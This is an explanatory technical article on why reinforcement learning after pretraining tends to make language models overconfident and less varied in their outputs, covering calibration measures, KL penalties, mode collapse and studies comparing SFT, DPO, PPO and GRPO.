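# Loss of Calibration and Output Entropy after Reinforcement Learning, and What It Says about a Model's Knowledge of the World

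## What do calibration, entropy and competence measure in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of existing text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or carries out long tasks. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

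Reinforcement learning makes models succeed at more tasks, but it also often makes their probabilities overconfident and their outputs less varied. These changes may mean that a model has lost knowledge of answers other than its most likely one, depending on what its probabilities measured before the training and what they measure after it.

### Predicting text and succeeding at tasks

The network that comes out of pretraining is the base model. Its training has a single aim, a low log loss (many papers call it cross-entropy loss). At each token of a text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the log loss of the text is the average:

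log loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before it), for a text of T tokens

With natural logarithms, the log loss at one step is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it faced eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent in information theory because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so better predictions make shorter files.

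Perplexity is a limited measure of a language model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) objects that it covers only pretraining and that scores depend on the data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens spreads the same total loss over fewer of them, so perplexity per token rises even though the model predicts the text just as well.

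Competence is the share of tasks that a model completes. Researchers often report it as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The losses in the comparison are those of the base models, so they don't show whether the finished o3 predicts the same text better or worse than its base model.

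### What post-training adds

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush and then governors, senators and scraps of web-page text, because documents on the internet continue in this way. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

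Most post-training uses one or more of four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on chosen example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then trains the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on such preferences, without fitting a reward model or sampling new responses during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check of the final answer, such as comparing it with an answer key in mathematics or running tests on code.

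Developers who use reinforcement learning usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, typically the one from which the training started. The training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward.

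According to what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training mostly draws out potential that the base model already has from pretraining. Lambert expects this to hold for lighter post-training recipes, but less and less for frontier models, whose developers use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For a model that answers questions, the event is that the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

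The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ over groups (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and six are right. These answers form one group with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.9, so the ECE is 0.30, all of it from overconfidence. If the model gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are right, that second group has no gap, and the ECE over all twenty answers falls to ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. Ten answers is a small sample, but a calibrated model would get six or fewer right out of ten at 90% confidence only about once in eighty tries.

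ECE depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and it is easy to satisfy, because a model that attached its overall accuracy to every answer would score zero. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, since its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer is right with probability q and the model reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. In the example of ten answers, reporting 90% each time gives a Brier score of 0.33, and reporting 60% would have given 0.24. A model that could also distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would score lower still. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, which matters a good deal for base models.

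Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a network computes, the confidence a model states in words when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model may be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another, so a claim about calibration means little unless it specifies which. Developers rarely publish calibration results for any of the three. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent models, whereas OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 documented the effect of RLHF on calibration.

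### Entropy

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. It is zero when one output is certain and highest when all outputs are equally likely. It does not depend on which output is correct.

What calibration, entropy and competence measure depends heavily on what counts as an output. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for the capital of France, to which a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy over whole responses is then 1.57 bits, but the entropy over meanings is zero, because every response gives the same answer. Over tokens, all 1.57 bits are at the first token, because "Paris", "It" or "The" determines the rest of the response. In general, the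 entropy of whole responses is the sum of the next-token entropies in a response, averaged over the responses the model would produce. The average entropy per token can therefore fall simply because the responses have grown longer.

Grouping responses by meaning also makes it possible to measure a model's confidence in free-form answers. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses to a question, use a second model to reduce each one to a short canonical answer, and define semantic confidence as the share of responses that give the most common answer. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time.

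Low entropy and poor calibration often occur together in reward-trained models, but neither implies the other. On four-option questions, a model that gives its top answer 97% probability and each of the others 1% has an entropy of only 0.24 bits, yet it is calibrated on its top answers if they are right 97% of the time. A model that gives its top answer 40% and each of the others 20% has an entropy of 1.92 bits, but if its top answers are right 75% of the time, it is underconfident by 35 points. So training that raises a model's confidence harms calibration only to the extent that accuracy doesn't rise with it.

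### A forecast or a choice

A base model's output probabilities are predictions of how text continues. If the model puts 60% on "B" after an exam question, that is an estimate of how often "B" follows text like this. It reflects which answer is correct only insofar as the text that follows exam questions tends to be right.

Reinforcement learning uses the same numbers differently. It treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the situation is the sequence of tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the distribution that used to be a prediction. The network's architecture doesn't have to change. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write that a generative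 model should capture a whole distribution of samples, while a policy should pick the best action.

The two purposes can require very different probabilities. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a large class of questions, of which 60% have the answer B and 40% have the answer C. Log loss is lowest if the model puts 60% on B and 40% on C. Now suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that samples from its forecast earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always answers B earns 0.60. Reward alone therefore pushes the probability of B towards 100%, although the evidence about these questions has not changed. Always answering B is the best policy available, but a calibration test that treats the new probability as a confidence will record an ECE of 0.40, because the model is certain of answers that are right 60% of the time.

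Lambert illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat whose policy turns the heater on, with probability 1, whenever the room is below 70°F. That 1 is the probability of an action, not a forecast that the room will reach 70°F. A forecast would concern how the temperature changes once the heater is on. A world model approximates probabilities of this second kind, those with which actions change the state of an environment. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses "world model" for the prediction of arbitrary documents, but "text predictor" is a safer name for a base model. The distinction matters because the theorems proving that a sufficiently competent agent must encode a predictive model are about environments and actions, and a model could in principle get worse at predicting other people's prose without getting worse at predicting the results of its own actions.

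Real post-trained models fall between the two cases. SFT still minimizes log loss, so it still produces a forecast, but of the example responses rather than of internet text. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model's probabilities, which preserves some of the old forecast. Overconfidence will still mislead a user who reads 99% as a 99% chance of being correct, whatever the number's proper interpretation. The distinction between forecasts and policies therefore doesn't excuse overconfidence, but it does mean that overconfident outputs alone don't show that a model lacks knowledge.

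### Lost, hidden or unexpressed

If a reward-trained model's probabilities are poor forecasts, three things may have happened to the base model's predictive knowledge, and each can be examined with different tests.

The knowledge may be lost, meaning that nobody could recover it from the trained model without new data. There is evidence for this only if rescaling the output probabilities, changing the prompt and decoding the network's internal activations all fail to recover it. Further training on ordinary text is harder to interpret because it supplies new data. If prediction improves, the model may have recovered the old knowledge or learned it again. Li and colleagues compare the trained model with the base model after giving both the same extra training. This shows whether a deficit persists, but a persistent deficit could still mean that the knowledge is merely hard to reach.

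The knowledge may instead be hidden, meaning that it can be recovered from the trained model but the model does not use it. Researchers can test whether it is recoverable with a method too simple to supply the knowledge itself. A good candidate is dividing all the scores behind the output probabilities by one constant, the temperature, because a single number cannot contain facts about thousands of separate questions. Researchers can also check the model's rankings with the Shannon game, which Li and colleagues adopt for this purpose. The score is the number of wrong tokens that a model ranks above the true next one, so a model whose probabilities have become extreme but kept their order would still do well. More elaborate decoders need a control, since a large enough decoder can learn to make the forecasts on its own. To show that the model does not use the recovered forecast, a researcher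 would have to alter it inside the network and find that the model's behaviour stays the same.

The knowledge may instead be unexpressed, so that it still guides the model's choices but no longer shows in its output probabilities. We can test for this by varying the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% when a mistake loses 1 point and 90% when it loses 9. If the model switches to abstaining on the questions where its chance of being right falls below this threshold as c rises, some graded estimate of that chance must be guiding the choice, even if the model answers or abstains with near-certainty every time.

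For agents, a researcher can also measure prediction and action separately at the same moment. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) does this at 710 decision points in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It measures the log probability the model gives to the true next observation, minus that of a mismatched one, and the model's probability distribution over possible actions. If the model were nearly certain of its action but still predicted observations well, that would show that its ability to predict had survived the loss of entropy in its actions. To show that the prediction guides the action, the researcher would have to change the prediction and see the action change with it.

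Different interpretations could be true of different kinds of knowledge in the same model. For example, a single training run could erase a base model's knowledge of how news stories are worded, leave its uncertainty about trivia recoverable by changing the temperature, and preserve its predictions about a software environment, which it would still use in every action it takes there.

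## Why are base models calibrated, and how far does reinforcement learning undo it?

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They cover part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI grouped the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer options into bins and plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, where probability equals frequency, and its ECE is 0.007. After post-training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for RLHF, the ECE rises to 0.074.

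The second figure, 0.074, understates how overconfident GPT-4 had become in its preferred answers, because the plots include all four options. The four probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one option is correct, so if the top option's probability is too high by d, the other three are too low by a total of d. The average gap over the four options is then 2d/4, half the overconfidence in the top one. If all the errors followed this pattern, an ECE of 0.074 would mean about 15 percentage points of overconfidence in the top answer, and 0.007 would mean about 1.5.

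OpenAI compared only the start and the end of post-training, so the plots can't show which stage reduced calibration. They also don't explain why a model trained to continue internet text should assign probabilities to its exam answers that match how often those answers are right.

### How log loss produces calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both free-form and multiple-choice answers. It starts with a collapsing function, which assigns every possible response to a class, for example by grouping responses that have the same meaning. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its responses, so a model that computes only token probabilities also implicitly assigns a probability to each answer. The highest of these is the model's semantic confidence.

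Suppose that on all the questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple edit would then improve its log loss. On those questions, multiply the probability of every response in the top class by the same factor, slightly below 1, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. If we write the factor as e^τ, the confidence as c and the accuracy as a, the average log loss per response changes by

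ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. A small negative τ therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive τ lowers it if confidence falls short. τ = 0 minimizes the loss only when c = a. In the example, the best edit reduces the confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per response. If the model had been 99% confident with the same accuracy, the best edit would have lowered the loss by 1.18.

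Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no edit of this kind lowers its log loss, even if the factor varies with the model's confidence. They prove that, for any collapsing function and any distribution of questions, a model is perfectly calibrated on its top classes if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. Similarly, a model that is nearly locally loss-optimal is nearly calibrated.

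The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a model. To argue that it does, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a network trained to lower its log loss throughout pretraining will already have made any improvement that is easy for it to learn. There is only a partial proof of this assumption. It is fairly weak, because it allows the model to be far from the best possible predictor. A model that answers few trivia questions correctly can still be calibrated if it gives its answers low probabilities. But the assumption must hold for the test questions in particular, so they need to resemble a reasonable share of the training text. It may fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

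Calibration also depends on when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise, which may be why some of these classifiers are severely overconfident.

The remaining difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to adjust the probability of the first token, when several answers are still possible. The correct adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by 1 − g + g·e^τ, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here g is the chance that the response will end in the top class if that token comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the network could make this adjustment if it had access to g. Before it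 starts to write, the network therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

A reward for correct answers has no such balancing point. As in the earlier example with answers B and C, if the top answer is right more often than the others, more confidence in it means more reward, all the way to 100%. A KL penalty slows this down but isn't designed to produce c = a either.

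Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument about DPO. DPO's loss depends on how much the probability of the preferred response has risen relative to that of the rejected one since the start of training, and a larger relative increase always lowers the loss on that pair. The loss does not tie a response's absolute probability to how often that response is right. These arguments remove the reason to expect a reward-trained model to be calibrated, but they don't prove that it must be miscalibrated.

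### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and deliberately hard factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and compared the semantic confidence with the accuracy of the most common answer.

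When base models answered directly, nearly all of them were well calibrated, and it made little difference whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The theory predicts this, since it requires a model to be able to predict its own answers, whether or not they are correct.

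*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion with tests of Pythia, a family of eight base models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. On next-token prediction, models of every size had an ECE below 0.1. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calibration improved very early and then stayed good while accuracy kept rising, so an undertrained model could already be calibrated. On MMLU, all the Pythia models scored barely above chance, but the larger ones had lower ECEs because they were less confident in answers that were mostly guesses.

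Many of the post-trained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' evaluations were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. These models typically go through several kinds of training, so the results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A narrower comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT on instructions, and one with the same kind of SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT minimizes log loss and DPO doesn't. But DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning on a model's own samples.

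*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence after preference training to preference collapse, in which a model learns to put almost all its probability on the preferred kind of response and then does the same on questions where it should be uncertain.

Reinforcement learning may also shift some of a model's uncertainty into differences between its answers to paraphrases of a question, which a test with one fixed prompt can't detect. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base version of Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, and pooling its answers over several wordings improved its calibration little. In the chat model, a larger share of the variation in answers came from differences in wording. Such a model can put nearly all its probability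 on one answer, and then on a different answer when someone rephrases the question.

### Reasoning before the answer

Base models can also lose calibration without reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they wrote out a chain of thought first.

This follows from how semantic confidence counts samples. Suppose a model works through a word problem 50 times, reaches the right answer 30 times and makes different mistakes in the other 20. Its semantic confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right. If most problems in the set are like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it.

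Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration fails when a model doesn't know its own answers in advance. A model that needs to reason usually can't tell where the reasoning will end, so it couldn't have made the correction during pretraining that would have calibrated it. The researchers tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models. For each model and style of answer, they used a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the LoRA predicted its answers well, and less so where it predicted them badly, as with chains of thought.

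Training for reward could improve calibration on problems like these. If the most common answer is nearly always right and reinforcement learning raises its share of the answers from 60% to 95%, confidence moves towards accuracy. The effect depends on the problems. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

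### When supervised fine-tuning does the damage

Zhu and colleagues also followed a model through post-training, and their results seem to contradict the Mistral comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions (SFT), then applied RLHF with PPO. Instruction tuning made calibration worse, and RLHF did not significantly worsen it further over three passes through its data.

The details of the SFT explain much of the difference. The most harmful dataset was Alpaca, 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, so many of its examples are close variants of one another. OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, did less harm. After one pass over it, the model was even better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its calibration got worse with every further pass. This looks like overfitting. The argument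 from log loss applies to text that the model hasn't seen, drawn from a distribution like that of the test. A model trained for three passes on a small, uniform dataset can keep lowering its loss on those examples while its loss on other text rises, and the argument then gives no reason to expect good calibration.

The tests differed as well. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence in the next token of ordinary text, in the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and in the letters of MMLU answers. The first two tasks involve predicting documents, which a model may do worse after learning to write like an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues judged answers by whether their meaning was right, which depends much less on style.

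Zhu and colleagues tested RLHF under conditions that limited how much it could harm calibration. They applied it to the Alpaca-tuned model, whose calibration had already suffered, and trained only a LoRA to save computing power. In their SFT experiments, LoRA models also kept their calibration much better than models in which every weight could change, and their ECE often changed by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next. The experiment therefore shows that light RLHF need not worsen a model whose calibration is already damaged, but it provides little evidence about a long run that updates all the weights. The two studies are compatible if SFT preserves calibration when it avoids overfitting, and if preference or reward training harms calibration once it has changed the model enough.

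Xie and colleagues at Amazon compared the methods more directly. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with SFT, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. The data covered seven tasks. Four were classification problems, such as yes-or-no questions and sorting news stories by topic, where confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. The other three were mathematics and trivia tasks. In these, the model wrote an answer and then had to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was correct, and confidence was the relative probability of "Yes".

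They reported two measures, ECE and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Qwen model, whose original training had ended with GRPO, started with an average ECE of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.806. SFT improved them to 0.034 and 0.879. DPO and further GRPO both made the model's confidence less reliable.

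Other open models had a similar profile at the outset. Across five of them, average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, so confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while average ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Confidence typically stayed near zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one above some threshold. GLM-4 9B was a partial exception, with ECEs between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks but between 0.137 and 0.315 when it judged its own free-form answers.

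Xie and colleagues recommend a round of SFT after reinforcement learning to repair the model's confidence. For tasks that need free-form answers, the model generates its own solutions and trains on the correct ones, which keeps its style of reasoning intact. Training on its own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the original GSM8K solutions lowered it to 83.1%. A system that used the repaired confidence to look up documents only when the model was unsure got 95% of the possible accuracy gain on TriviaQA with 58% of the lookups.

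Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improves the reinforcement-trained model's calibration, but this doesn't show that the model had kept calibrated forecasts all along. The SFT data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, so the model could have learned from them how often it was right. The rise in AUROC supports this explanation. Applying the same increasing function to every confidence in a task, as a temperature does for yes-or-no judgements, preserves their order and so can't change the AUROC. SFT must therefore have changed how the model ranked its answers by confidence.

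### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

For models that reason at length, how much calibration is lost depends on when one measures it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. SFT used correct solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the smaller model wrote its own solutions and the larger one supplied target probabilities for every token.

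Li, Du and colleagues score confidence as the average of −log p over the few most likely next tokens. The score is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the others then have probabilities close to zero, which makes their −log p large. Since the score isn't a probability of being right, it has no expected calibration error (ECE). They measured how well it separates success from failure on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

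The score at the end of the prompt, taken before any reasoning, should indicate which problems the model will solve. Its average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.644 after distillation and only 0.320 after reinforcement learning. Li, Du and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-trained model is worse at judging difficulty, but a score with no information would give 0.5, and 0.320 is well below that. On MATH500 the AUROC was 0.255, so in about three out of four pairs of one solved and one failed problem, the failed problem had the higher score. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. The model's first-token probabilities therefore still contained information about difficulty, but with the sign reversed. This may be because the first token of a solution is often a stock opening, and a strong preference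 for one opening needn't mean that the model is likely to succeed.

A model's confidence can become more or less informative about correctness as it reasons. After reinforcement learning, correct and incorrect solutions start with almost the same confidence, but they separate quickly once the model has committed to an approach. After SFT, correct solutions have higher confidence for most of their length, so a confidence cutoff can stop weak attempts early. On AIME 2024, such a cutoff raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% and reduced token use to 30% of the original. The distilled model's confidence is higher for correct solutions at first but later becomes higher for incorrect ones.

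A model's confidence in its finished solutions was more useful after reinforcement learning than after SFT or distillation. After reinforcement learning, taking the most common answer among all samples gave an average accuracy of 57.4%, and counting only the most confident tenth of the samples raised it to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy after SFT, from 59.8% to 54.4%, and after distillation, from 58.5% to 53.5%. The largest gain after reinforcement learning was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, but accuracy on MATH500 also rose, from 83.2% to 86.7%.

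Good ranking does not make the reinforcement-trained model calibrated. A model that gave 99.9% confidence to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones would rank them perfectly and still be badly overconfident. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to report confidence before and after reasoning, found that methods that improve calibration error (ECE) can worsen ranking (AUROC), and vice versa. Still, good ranking is evidence that the model has a usable signal of when it is wrong after reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics and for one 7-billion-parameter model.

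### Overconfidence in words

A model can also state its confidence, for instance by ending an answer with "Confidence: 9" on a scale of 0 to 10. In early assistants trained with RLHF, such as ChatGPT, this stated confidence was often better calibrated than the output probabilities.

RLHF can inflate stated confidence through the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response as the worse of two. When a bad response came with high confidence and a good one with low confidence, the reward models rated the bad response higher much more often than they did without the confidence scores. Training with these reward models therefore gives a model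 an incentive to express high confidence regardless of what it knows.

Leng and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in finished models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, models trained only with SFT stated a range of confidences, while versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly stated confidences at the top of the scale.

Yet in their main experiments, ordinary PPO didn't always worsen calibration. They tested Llama3-8B before and after PPO on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the ECE was lower after PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. Higher accuracy explains much of this. On an object-counting task with reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 63.4% and ECE fell from 0.455 to 0.365. Both ECEs are almost exactly the share of wrong answers, as one would expect of a model that reports near-certainty every time. Its confidence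 was already that high before PPO and could hardly rise further, so the ECE fell because more of its answers were right. For Mistral-7B without reasoning, the ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

The prompts in that PPO training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for confident scores could have little effect. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for one. With the ordinary reward model, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA without reasoning was 0.222, compared with 0.173 after PPO on the original prompts. With these new prompts and a reward model retrained to prefer low confidence on bad responses, it was 0.121. The runs with ECEs of 0.222 and 0.121 differed only in the reward model, which is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence.

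RLVR has no learned reward model, so it avoids this bias, but checking the final answer doesn't reward accurate stated confidence either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was miscalibrated both in the starting models and after RLVR. A supervised stage before reinforcement learning improved calibration, especially when combined with rewards that score the stated confidence. But the supervised stage alone lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.657 to 0.612, meaning the models' confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

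Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most common benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They also cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own earlier output than when it is presented as the user's. Because the question and answer are the same in both cases, a lack of knowledge about the subject can't explain the extra confidence.

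## Why does training for reward narrow a model's outputs, and are the other answers gone?

Consider a question with three possible answers, to which a base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. During reinforcement learning each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, so a policy that gives answer i with probability pᵢ earns on average

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃

This average is highest when the policy always gives the same highest-reward answer, so some policy with zero entropy is always optimal. If the first two answers are correct and earn 1 while the third earns 0, any mixture of the first two is also optimal. If the first two earn 1 and 0.9 instead, the only optimal policy is to give the first answer every time.

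Even when two answers earn exactly the same reward, training can favour one of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on the average reward for a policy with one adjustable score per answer. They prove that ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where the advantage a is an answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the likelier one has the larger product, so its lead grows. In the example, by the time the wrong answer has fallen from 20% to 1%, the two correct answers are at 78% and 21%. When the wrong answer reaches 0.1%, they are at 90% and 10%.

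Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential and inevitable, but for tied answers it is much slower, because the advantages shrink towards zero as the errors disappear. In the example, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. They also write that the result holds regardless of KL regularization, but a KL penalty changes the objective so that the best policy is no longer deterministic.

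### What a KL penalty preserves

Write bᵢ for the base probabilities. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximizes

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ)

over all probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative must be the same number λ for every answer:

rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/bᵢ) − β = λ

Solving for pᵢ and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

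pᵢ = bᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ bⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum. This maximum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. That is why Korbak, Perez and Buckley compare this kind of training to Bayesian inference.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that answers with equal rewards keep their base ratio, because they have the same multiplier. In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of each correct answer against the wrong one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The wrong answer all but disappears, and the correct ones end with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.66 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), even though the ratio between the correct answers is still 5 to 3.

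A small difference in reward can make an answer very rare. If the first two answers earn 1 and 0.9 and β is 0.01, the gap of 0.1 again becomes a factor of e¹⁰, and the second answer's probability falls from 30% to about 0.003%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if the base model's probabilities are all above zero. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but a user who samples a few hundred answers will probably never see one with a probability of 0.003%.

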